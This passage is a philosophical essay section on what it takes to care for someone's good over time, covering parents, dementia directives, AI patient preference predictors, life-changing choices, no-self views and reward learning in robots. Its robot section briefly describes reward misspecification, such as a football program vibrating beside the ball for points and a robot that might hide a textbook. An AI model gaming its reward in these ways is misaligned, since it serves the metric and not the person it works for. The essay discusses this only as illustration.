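Feinberg also thought parents should respect the inclinations a child has from heredity and her earliest years. Millum answers that a shy child still benefits from practising her social skills and a lazy one from exercise. A parent following either piece of advice has to notice what the child is like. Ruth has to know that Ines is shy before she can decide whether to push her, and the answer may be different in two years.

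By then, some of the decisions may no longer be Ruth's. Millum says that a child who can think for herself to some extent deserves some respect for her present preferences, even before she is fully autonomous. In an example from Mianna Lotz, a child with atheist parents wants to go to a church meeting. Lotz thinks the parents should allow it because of the child's right to an open future, but Millum thinks respect for what the child wants now explains the case just as well. A parent of a seven-year-old mostly has to predict what will be good for her. As the child gets older, her own view becomes better evidence, and eventually she is entitled to decide for herself even when her mother knows better. Christian holds that true care includes helping people get to where they no longer need it.

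Ruth's concern for Ines has to last while much of her model of Ines's good changes. When Ines was born, Ruth knew what was good for babies but almost nothing about what would be good for Ines. If she had kept her first-year model, she would have been a terrible mother by the tenth year. This case is the best support so far for the success reading, because nobody could raise a child well for eighteen years without a model that stayed accurate. It supports the constitutive reading less, since Ruth loved Ines before she had much of a model of her.

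A parent can also keep a model accurate by shaping the child to fit it, which has little to do with benevolence. Millum sees nothing wrong in itself with parents shaping what their children come to want. He thinks we would criticise parents who made no attempt to shape a child's moral character. But a father might decide before his son is born that the boy will take over the family firm, and bring him up to want nothing else. His model may stay accurate for forty years without his learning anything from his son. We would find out more about his concern for his son if the boy said at fifteen that he wanted to be a nurse.

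## A patient with dementia whose wishes have changed

Unlike a child, who has not yet formed the values by which she will judge her own life, a person with dementia may have held such values for fifty years and then lost them. The people who look after her have to decide whether those values should still guide how they treat her.

### Margo's directive

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin retells the meetings between Andrew Firlik, a medical student, and Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. Firlik found her severely incapacitated but also "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin then asks readers to imagine that Margo, while her mind was intact, had signed an advance directive, which gives instructions for when she can't make medical decisions. In it she refused everything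 except palliative treatment if she developed dementia, partly because she thought a worthwhile life required self-awareness.

Suppose Margo now has pneumonia, antibiotics would almost certainly cure her, and her daughter Helen has to decide whether she gets them. Helen loves her mother and has known her all her life. She remembers Margo as a proud, independent woman who would have refused the antibiotics, but the Margo she visits now hums along to the radio every afternoon and shows no wish to die. Helen therefore has two models of her mother's good, each of which fits one stage of Margo's life, and they support opposite decisions.

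If Margo had signed the directive because she expected to be miserable, Helen could treat it as a mistaken prediction. But Margo objected to living without self-awareness, and that objection still applies even though she is happy.

### Two rules for carers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards that courts use for decisions on behalf of patients who can't decide for themselves. Each amounts to a rule about which model should guide the carer. Under substituted judgment, Helen tries to work out what Margo would choose in her present circumstances if she could decide, so she needs a model of Margo's own values, however unusual. Under best interests, Helen chooses what would be good for Margo, which courts have usually taken to mean what any reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain.

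Substituted judgment rests on respect for autonomy, and the best-interests standard rests on beneficence. On the orthodox legal view, respect for autonomy comes first, so carers should follow the patient's directive if she left one and otherwise use substituted judgment. They should turn to best interests only if she never had the capacity to decide, or if they know too little about her former values.

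In principle, a best-interests decision can be as personal as a substituted judgment. If a young woman has never been able to make complex medical decisions but loves dancing, her carer should count the loss of dancing against a treatment that would end it. The carer would then be doing much the same as someone using substituted judgment, but wouldn't have to treat the woman's wishes as decisive.

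*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that the carer ought to do it. Margo's directive largely answers the counterfactual question. Helen's difficulty is with the normative claim. That claim is easiest to accept when a patient is permanently unconscious, because her present interests can't conflict with her earlier ones.

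### Dworkin's case for following the directive

Dworkin thinks Helen should withhold the antibiotics. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which are in what a person values becoming a reality. Experiential interests lapse when the person can no longer enjoy the experience, so there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she loved at six. Critical interests can persist even if the person will never experience their being met. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, his friends can look after it for his sake even after he dies.

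Margo's wish not to live on with dementia is a critical interest. Dworkin holds that the wish is still hers, although she no longer understands it, and that it still outweighs her enjoyment of the radio. On this view, Helen's model of her mother at sixty is still accurate about what is good for Margo, and nothing Margo does now could make it inaccurate. The aunt's idea of her nephew, by contrast, was out of date. Helen's model is about as stable as a model can be, but a carer who relied on it alone could stop paying attention to the patient.

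Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, also argues from autonomy. He thinks the point of autonomy is to let each of us shape a life around our own values. The idea that people usually know best what is good for them doesn't fully explain why we respect their choices, he argues, because we let people smoke even when they agree that smoking is bad for them. In his view, someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life around her values, so her present wishes lack the authority of autonomous choices, though they may still help to show what is in her best interests. Her earlier decision about how her life should end keeps its authority under what Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

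He supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions but begs for one when he needs it to survive. In one version he is in his right mind when he begs, and in another he is temporarily deranged. In both versions, the doctors are confident that he will later be appalled if they give him the blood.

| | Able to direct his or her own life now? | Appalled later if treated? | Dworkin's verdict |
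|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Witness | Yes | Yes | Give the transfusion |
| Deranged Witness | No | Yes | Withhold it |
| Margo | No | No | Follow the directive |

Dworkin infers that the Witness's capacity makes the difference, since both men would be appalled later. This is the weakest step in the argument from autonomy, because the comparison shows only that later regret is not enough to justify overriding a plea. Regret may still be necessary. The deranged Witness will recover and have to live with what the doctors did, but Margo will never be horrified to learn that Helen gave her antibiotics. A reader who would withhold the blood may be thinking of the man who will recover, which is no reason to let Margo die.

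Dworkin accepts that his view has "austere consequences". It implies that if a patient who signed such a directive pleads to live, respecting his autonomy requires us to deny him treatment. Dworkin says we may have other good reasons to treat him, or be unable to bring ourselves to refuse, but we would then be violating his autonomy.

### Dresser on present interests

The law professor Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a carer's decision can affect only the present and the future. It is unfortunate if Margo's earlier wishes go unfulfilled, but Helen can't help the woman who had them by letting the present patient die. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concluded that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a blunter version of this general approach, in which it is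 "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

Helen would then give the antibiotics. She would also need a different sort of model, one she keeps accurate by watching what her mother enjoys this month. The President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, likewise held that no legal document can replace wise and loving choices made when the decision arises. It still thought people should name someone they trust to make those choices.

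Dresser's argument is weakest where it infers which interests matter from what Helen can affect. The sailor's friends can also affect only the future, yet they can still do something he cared about. Suppose Margo had been a vegetarian for fifty years and now eats whatever is on her plate. If only her present interests counted, Helen would have no reason to ask the nursing home for vegetarian meals, but many families would insist on them. Dresser could accept the meals, since Margo would enjoy them almost as much, and still refuse to let Margo die. But then Dresser would be accepting that past values count, and would have to explain how much present enjoyment a carer may sacrifice for them.

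### Jaworska on what patients still value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes a premise in each of Dworkin's arguments. She denies that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and she questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy.

In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jaworska points out that autonomy in Dworkin's sense combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them. Dementia can destroy the ability to act on values while leaving the ability to hold them. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still be convinced that helping others is good, but be too confused to help anyone because her short-term memory is failing. Jaworska thinks the ability to value matters most. On this view, the patient's present values have authority, and the carer's job includes helping her act on them.

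So Helen has to find out whether her mother still values anything or only enjoys things. Humming along to the radio is evidence of enjoyment. Worrying whenever Helen looked ill would be better evidence that Margo still cared about her daughter and not just about having company. But it may be impossible to tell valuing from enjoyment in a patient who can't explain herself, and a patient with advanced dementia may no longer value anything. Jaworska's argument from valuing would then give Helen no reason to set the directive aside, however happy Margo was.

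Seana Shiffrin thinks a key point of autonomy is to let people control their experiences through their own choices, so the ability to choose is enough to give someone a claim to have her choices respected. Defenders of Dworkin can reply that acting on one's values matters far more than controlling everyday things like the radio.

Jaworska's view faces a further difficulty even with patients who clearly do value things. A woman may once have prized independence above everything and also loved her family. Dementia removes the first value and leaves the second, though she never reconsidered independence and decided it mattered less than she had thought. Jaworska has to explain why the smaller set of values left by the disease should outrank the larger set the woman chose.

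### McMahan on weak links over time

Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if the woman with dementia were not the person who signed the directive. Jeff McMahan's argument in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) applies even if she is the same person. He argues that our special concern for our own past and future should weaken as our psychological connections to them weaken. He calls interests that we discount in this way "time-relative".

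Suppose that avoiding life with dementia mattered 10 to Margo when she signed the directive, that going on living matters 4 to her now, and that the connection between the two stages is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. From Margo's present standpoint, her earlier wish counts for 10 × 0.1 = 1, much less than 4. From her earlier standpoint, her present wish to live counts for only 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this Helen can't settle the matter by asking what Margo has reason to want for herself, because the answer depends on which stage of Margo's life she asks about. This makes the conflict much like one between two people.

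Perhaps surprisingly, McMahan thinks the earlier interests, and so the directive, should take priority if the patient is no longer a person, meaning a rational and autonomous being. The earlier interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life, and he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in continuing to live. In the example, this amounts to comparing 10 with 4 at full strength.

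The doubt about the 4 is the weakest part of his case, as Jaworska argues in reply. She thinks a period of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while the patient's survival is at stake now. She also gives extra weight to an interest a person still has. If she is right, McMahan's method could favour giving the antibiotics. It certainly would if Margo had signed only to avoid complicating relations with relatives she didn't much care about.

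David DeGrazia has suggested that the earlier Margo's concern for her later self should be stronger if she saw dementia as a real chapter of her own life. Jaworska finds this odd, because it makes rational concern for one's own future partly a matter of choice.

None of these philosophers has to hold that Helen would lack benevolence if she decided the other way. Whether she withholds the antibiotics or gives them, she could be acting for her mother's sake and be wrong only about what is good for her mother. So the case gives little support to the constitutive reading. It does create a problem for the success reading, because we can't say whether Helen has benefited Margo until we know whose values determine Margo's good.

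### How well relatives predict

Margo wrote a directive, but according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never do, and those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. Relatives then have to judge for themselves what the patient would have wanted.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler searched for every published study of how accurately surrogates (relatives or others chosen to decide for a patient) predict the patient's wishes. Researchers typically describe a hypothetical illness to a patient, ask which treatments she would want, and ask the surrogate to guess her answers. The review covered 16 studies, and surrogates guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time, according to Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness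 to limit life-sustaining care* (2006). Accuracy ranged from about 58 to 70 per cent across several scenarios. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those the law would have appointed by default.

An accuracy of 68 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If 70 out of 100 patients would want to be resuscitated, a stranger who answered "yes" for all of them would be right 70 per cent of the time. The true proportion differs from one treatment to another, so we can't conclude that relatives know nothing. But many of them had known the patient for years, and that seems to have helped them surprisingly little with a question they had perhaps never discussed.

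This bears on the success reading because even a lasting, detailed model of someone's good can fail in circumstances neither person has faced. It also limits the evidence reading, since a husband's wrong guess about whether his wife would want a ventilator is almost no evidence that he doesn't love her.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues, compared statistical models with partners at predicting whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used only demographic facts, another added the kind of data found in health records, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. That is hardly higher than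 the 68 per cent in the 2006 review, but the comparison with partners is more informative because it comes from the same sample. However, it covers only one question.

### A predictor built from a person's own words

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of such a tool back to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people and using traits such as age, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons.

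Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version they call the P4. Developers would take a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and train it further on material by or about one patient, such as emails, health records, interviews and perhaps social media posts. Doctors could then describe a treatment to the model and ask what the patient would probably have chosen. The P4 would help relatives and doctors, who would still make the decision.

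Testing of the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) has barely begun. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They cite a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks, but that study wasn't about medical treatment. National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size and no comparison with relatives, so the figure is hard to interpret. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, note that earlier work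 found about 70 per cent accuracy for average patient choices and left it unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ, which a P4 would have to do.

Some objections concern the data. People present a flattering version of themselves online, and a model may reproduce the views most common in its original training text when the patient's own were unusual. Earp and colleagues answer that people also manage how they appear in conversations about end-of-life care, and that developers can adjust how strongly the personal material counts. They want critics to compare the P4 with relatives rather than with perfect knowledge. That standard is fair but hard to apply, because a patient who has lost capacity can't confirm what she would have wanted, and if she recovers, she may have changed. Researchers can test predictions only on people who can still answer, and then have to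 assume that the results apply to people who can't.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma. If a patient's messages contain clear evidence of what she wanted, it seems that relatives could look for it themselves. If the messages don't, a model trained on them has little evidence to use. Earp and his co-authors invite this objection when they imagine a P4 citing an old email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. A search of his inbox would have found it. A P4 would be more useful if it could combine many weak clues that no relative would notice, but researchers have yet to show that it can do this for medical decisions.

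Even if the prediction were perfectly accurate, Dworkin would not accept that the carers had respected the patient's autonomy. He requires a decision she actually made in the past about her present circumstances, and thinks others may not replace it with their judgment of which choice would best fit her character. A prediction would then count only as evidence about her best interests. At a conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025), a speaker similarly objected that autonomy matters partly because it lets people live with integrity, not only because it gets them what they prefer. Ballantyne and Style have suggested using the P4 to draft an advance directive while the patient can still read and correct it, which avoids the problem because she would then have made the decision herself.

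In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in four workshops to train an AI agent to speak for them in planning their care. They concluded that designers would have to keep users' expectations realistic and provide oversight of when such an agent starts and stops acting for someone.

The designers of a P4 for a patient like Margo would also have to choose which of her words to train it on. Earp and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that a P4 could include material from a patient's last few weeks or months, when relatives may not have seen her. But they want it to predict what she preferred when she was last autonomous, and Margo's recent months came long after that. If the training material stopped at her diagnosis, the P4 would probably advise Helen to withhold the antibiotics, but it might advise her to give them if the material included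 recordings of Margo talking happily in the nursing home.

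## A person facing a life-changing choice

Helen had to decide for a woman whose values had already changed. Leah, who is thirty-four, can't decide whether to have a child, and what she comes to value will depend on her choice. She loves her work, her quiet evenings and long trips abroad. She expects that if she became a mother, she would miss them much less than she would if she lost them now, and that if she stays childless they will matter to her even more. She asks her oldest friend, Joan, who has two children, what would be best for her.

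Joan has nothing to gain either way and wants whatever is best for Leah. After twenty years of friendship, she has an accurate model of what Leah enjoys and values. But that model describes Leah before the choice, and Leah is asking about her life after it.

### Why Leah can't just imagine it

Advice writers often encourage prospective parents to picture themselves in five or ten years. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally use this method to decide whether to have a first child. She borrows Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary couldn't have known beforehand whether it would delight or terrify her, so she had no grounds for assigning the experience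 a value.

Paul thinks Leah is in Mary's position. To choose rationally, Leah needs at least a rough idea of how good each outcome would be, and she wants to judge this by what each life would be like for her. But she can't know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one. Any value she gives it beforehand is a guess, even if it turns out to be right. Choosing not to have a child on this basis is no more rational, because she would be comparing a childless life with one she can't value.

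Leah can't avoid the difficulty by playing safe, because she doesn't know how good or bad the outcomes are and so can't tell which choice is the safe one. By contrast, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can order the steak to avoid a nasty surprise, because he has eaten good and bad meals before.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting Vegemite for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone deeply, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Having a child is usually both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also counts moving to a new country, going to war and facing a serious illness as transformative experiences.

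Some critics think Leah could know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have been through the transformation. This reply saves Paul's claim but narrows it, since we would have to know a good deal about Leah's past to tell whether it applies to her.

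### Whether a friend can know better

Leah wants to know what motherhood would be like for her, but Joan knows only her own experience of it. Paul doubts that even a perfect duplicate of Leah who had a child could convey this to Leah by describing it. But Paul allows that Leah could make an ordinary rational choice if the duplicate told her what value to give the experience. Paul dismisses the duplicate as science fiction, but the case suggests that someone can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa make this point with a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, and their reports would make it rational to look.

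A benefactor can often manage with knowledge of this sort. A doctor who has never had a migraine can still know that a patient would be better off without one. So Joan could try to find out how much other parents value being parents. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the method with invented figures for his own decision about whether to adopt. Suppose 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 per cent at 3, and 30 per cent at −12. If he takes these as his own chances, the expected value of being a parent is

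0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

He can compare this with the value of staying childless, and he never has to know what being a parent is like.

Paul has two answers. When she wrote, the survey evidence was mixed, but many measures suggested that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average. Anyone who went by those averages alone would stay childless, even if she had always longed for a child, and Paul finds it bizarre that rationality might require this. Her second answer is that someone who decided from statistics would be alienated from her own decision. Pettigrew replies that he would use the statistics only as evidence of what he himself would value.

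The charge of alienation is much weaker against Joan. She won't be living the life Leah chooses, so she gives up nothing of herself by treating Leah as one case among many. But it is a reason for Joan to pass on what she learns and leave the decision to Leah. Akhlaghi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose such experiences to discover who they will become.

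Sarah Moss raises an objection that is more of a problem for Joan. About 0.7 per cent of living people will die in the next year, but someone who knows only this doesn't know that Pettigrew has a 0.7 per cent chance of dying, because the rate may be quite different for men of 35. An average for all parents may be just as misleading about Leah. Joan knows that Leah is patient, sleeps badly and likes to be alone, but Paul saw too little evidence for anyone to predict from psychological traits who would be better off as a parent. Relatives who had known patients for years were also surprisingly poor at guessing which treatments the patients would want. Joan has probably learned less from their friendship than she thinks about which life would suit Leah.

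### Scoring the two lives

Even if Joan could predict how much Leah would value each life, Leah's answers would depend on when Joan asked her. Bricker meets this difficulty in *Prudence* (1980) when he considers how to judge whether someone has led a prudent life. We have to judge them by their own concept of the good, but people's values change throughout their lives.

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Bykvist thinks he should compare the two lives only by how he would feel about each while leading it. Suppose that as a husband he would rate married life 6 and single life 8, and that as a bachelor he would rate married life 5 and single life 3. On this view he should marry, because he would rate married life at 6 while leading it and single life at only 3, even though once married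 he will prefer being single.

Pettigrew also counts how the person feels when he makes the choice. He compares a person to an institution such as the University of Bristol, which lasts while its members come and go. Leah's present self is like its chief executive, deciding on behalf of all her selves. She relies on her present beliefs, but takes a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Leaving out her past selves for simplicity, suppose the scores are these:

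| | Having the child | Declining |
|---|---|---|
| Leah now | 4 | 6 |
| Leah later, if she makes that choice | 9 | 7 |

So as a mother she would give her life 9, and without a child she would give it 7. Let *w* be the weight on her present self, between 0 and 1, with the rest going to whichever future self comes to exist. Having the child then scores

4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*,

and declining scores

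6*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − *w*.

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.5. Having the child scores higher when *w* is 0.3 (7.5 to 6.7), and declining scores higher when *w* is 0.7 (6.3 to 5.5). Bykvist's rule seems to set *w* at 0, since Leah isn't yet leading either life, so it favours having the child. A friend who went only by what Leah values today would set *w* at 1 and advise her to decline.

### What Joan has to settle first

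Joan could know all four scores and still not know which choice was better for Leah, because she also needs the weight. Learning more about how Leah feels at each stage won't tell her what it is. Pettigrew thinks people can rationally set their own weights, largely as they like. Following Derek Parfit, he suggests they might give more weight to the selves most closely connected to them, for example by shared memories and values.

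If motherhood would change Leah more than staying childless would, Leah as a mother might get less weight than Leah without a child. Suppose Leah as a mother gets 0.4 and Leah without a child gets 0.6, with the rest going to the present Leah in each case. Having the child scores 6.0 and declining scores 6.6, so the weights favour the choice that changes her less.

Joan could ask Leah what weights to use, which Helen could not do with her mother. Asking seems respectful, but only the present Leah can answer, and she may not be fair to the mother she could become.

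The calculation also makes the large assumption that the mother's score of 9 and the childless Leah's score of 7 are on the same scale. Pettigrew points out that the numbers we use for someone's values depend on a choice of scale, as they do for temperature, and that it makes no sense to average Celsius readings with Fahrenheit ones. If the mother's numbers ran twice as high as everyone else's, her 9 would be 4.5 on their scale, and declining would be better whatever the weight.

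One proposed remedy scores everyone's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. Pettigrew rejects it, because a man could then make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself by imagining more horrible tortures. The economist John Harsanyi proposed relying on empathy, by asking someone whether she would rather be one person in one situation or another person in a different one. Joan has been both childless and a mother, so she may find this easier than Leah. But she would be judging from her own experience, and she may not remember her childless years fairly now that she loves her children. Pettigrew offers his own method of matching the scales, but it is an open question whether any such method works.

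The result can also depend on how much detail Joan includes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he distinguishes only between adopting her and not adopting her, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he also considers whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1. His solution is to include everything that any of his past, present or possible future selves cares about, but no friend has such a complete model of anyone.

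If benevolence required a single accurate model of Leah's good, nobody could be benevolent toward her on this question until someone had settled the weights and the scale. That is hard to believe of Joan, who sits up half the night talking it over with her. And if Joan helps Leah pay off a debt or recover from an illness, she probably raises all four scores, so Leah gains whatever the weights are. The success reading is therefore more plausible for advice about the child than for the other help a friend can give.

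### Being glad afterwards

Joan had doubts before having her first child and has been glad ever since. She is tempted to push Leah into having one because she is sure that Leah would thank her. Elizabeth Harman, whose view Pettigrew discusses, accepts this kind of reasoning when someone goes for a run because she will be glad afterwards, but thinks it fails in cases like Deborah's. Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. The virus will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will love her child, won't wish she had had a different one, and will be glad she didn't wait. Harman and Pettigrew still agree that she should wait.

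Later gladness is no better a guide for Leah. Suppose that as a mother she would rate life as a mother 9 and the childless life 2, while without a child she would rate the childless life 7 and life as a mother 3. She would be glad of her choice either way, so her gladness can't show which choice was better.

Pettigrew rejects the reasoning even for the run, unless we add further premises, because it relies on the wrong comparison. He leaves out the 2 and the 3 because they are scores for lives Leah would not be leading. He compares the 9 with the 7 and also takes her present scores into account.

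For the same reason, later regret doesn't show that a choice was wrong. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first gives him a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second gives him a pill that makes him hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream. With the first menu he would wish he had the ice cream, but he would still enjoy his dessert, so it is clearly the better choice.

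Joan therefore can't justify pushing Leah by predicting that Leah will be grateful. A similar problem affects "nudges", which steer people toward an option while leaving them free to refuse it. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges that help people choose what is best "as judged by themselves". But if the choice changes what people value, they may approve afterwards only because of that change. The same could happen with a machine that altered its user's preferences.

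### If no self persists

Leah might feel that the mother who would rate her life a 9 would not be her. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he may then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If Leah is right about the mother, Joan would be serving someone else's good if she recommended having the child because of the 9. Chan makes a similar point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should try to believe in God for the chance of infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person, the unbeliever would not benefit from that happiness.

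Parfit, a reductionist about persons, held that a person's existence over time consists only in facts about a body and a series of connected mental states, much as a nation's existence consists in facts about its people and territory. Once we know how closely the mother's mental life is connected to Leah's, there is no deeper fact about whether she is really Leah. But Parfit did not deny that persons exist, so on his view Joan can still wish Leah well, though she may have to treat the importance of the mother's good for the present Leah's sake as a matter of degree.

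The Indian Buddhist monk Śāntideva took a more radical position in the eighth century. In chapter 8 of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for those who seek awakening for the sake of all beings, he considers someone who ignores other people's pain because it doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva replies that the man's future pain doesn't hurt him now either, but he still tries to prevent it. If the man objects that he will be the one who suffers it, Śāntideva answers that he is mistaken, because no self lasts from now until then. He compares a series of mental states to a queue and a collection of mental and bodily parts to an army, neither of which is anything real beyond its members. He concludes that since suffering has no owner, we should prevent it wherever it occurs, simply because it is suffering.

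Someone who accepts that there is no lasting self could conclude that he has no reason to worry about even his own future pain. Śāntideva replies that nobody disputes that we should prevent suffering. If we should prevent any of it, we should prevent all of it, and if not, we have no reason to prevent our own. This is persuasive only if suffering is bad no matter who has it. A selfish person may never have believed that, and may have cared about his own pain only because he thought it was his.

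If Śāntideva is right, Joan could care about states instead of persons. She would want less pain and more joy in the world without wanting them for anyone. She would still have to know what causes pain and joy, but she would need a lasting model of Leah only if it helped her produce better states.

The main objection is that benevolence is wanting a person's good for her own sake, and a state such as pain or joy has no sake. Someone who only wanted a pain to stop would be as satisfied by the sufferer's painless death as by her recovery, as long as no joy was lost. Someone who only wanted more joy would be happy to see Leah replaced by a more cheerful woman. Joan would also face a different question, because the child's joys would count as much as Leah's, and which choice was best for Leah would no longer matter in itself.

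A Buddhist could reply that "Leah" is a useful name for a connected series of states, and that compassion is for people in this everyday sense. But then Joan is again caring about a person, and she still has to decide how much Leah's later states count. She could avoid that question by caring only about Leah as she is this evening, frightened and in need of company. This would still be benevolence toward someone, even if that someone lasted only until morning. Joan would then need to understand only what was good for Leah until morning.

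## A robot that learns what a person wants

Hana comes home at nine in the evening, drops a textbook on the table and lies down on the sofa. Her household robot could dim the lights and hold her calls, or it could clear the desk and test her on the next chapter. It can draw only on what its designers put into it, what it has seen Hana do, and what people have told it, whereas Joan had twenty years of friendship to draw on when Leah asked for advice.

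### Where the robot gets its idea of her

In his essay on machine care, Christian compares three ways of giving a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A machine that uses reinforcement learning typically starts by acting at random and learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward.

Designers can write the function themselves, but it will leave out anything they meant and didn't specify. Two graduate students gave a football-playing program a fraction of a goal for taking possession of the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, taking possession many times a second. If Hana's robot earned points for every minute she lay still, it might hide her textbook. Parents have the same trouble with incentives. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the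 toilet, and then found her forcing water on him. But parents, as Christian notes, use rewards as a short-term tactic to serve broader aims, while a machine of this kind has no broader aims.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches someone and infers the reward that person seems to be pursuing. Researchers at Stanford used this method to teach a model helicopter stunts by having it watch human pilots. Christian thinks a household robot could use it to do roughly what Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers did, such as passing someone an object she can't reach. The inferred reward represents the goals that show in a person's behaviour. It leaves out goals she can't demonstrate, perhaps because she is old and can hardly move, and it leaves out help she needs but never asks for. It also gives the robot no reason to refuse her anything. A robot that watched a compulsive gambler would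 infer that he wanted to gamble and help him do it.

The machine can also learn from comparisons. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, but they could neither describe one in numbers nor demonstrate it, so a person watched pairs of video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do it from a few hundred choices, made in about an hour. Developers now train chatbots in a similar way, but crowd-workers make the comparisons, so the function represents what a group of raters prefers. Christian likens the result to the answer a focus group would most approve of. A robot trained this way might know what most people want when they come home at nine without knowing anything about Hana.

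### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward function it infers. A robot that adopted the goals of a person getting her morning coffee would want coffee for itself. They also object that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she were acting alone. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her might slow down, explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare coffee.

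They therefore describe a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human H and a robot R. It has these parts:

- the state of the world, *s*, which both players see
- an action by each player, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ, which together affect the next state
- a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and which only she knows
- a reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players receive.

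The game begins with a randomly chosen θ and first state, and both players know how likely each value of θ was to be chosen. They try to maximize the expected total reward, in which later rewards may count for less.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning. In one of the paper's examples, *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q* to the human. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each would be worth 1. But if she made two staples, the robot would infer that she probably much preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So she does better to make one of each, which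 loses her 0.02 at first but avoids misleading the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with the problem economists study when one person hires another, which arises because the hired person has desires of his own. Unlike Clara's adviser, the robot has no separate payoff, so its interests can't conflict with the person's, though it may not know what she wants. Its aim also doesn't depend on having a good model of her. From the first move it pursues whatever reward θ describes, much as Tom could want Nora to have whatever was good for her before he knew what that was. This aim has the structure of genuine concern, but the robot may not have any concern for her, because a payoff in a game is only a number.

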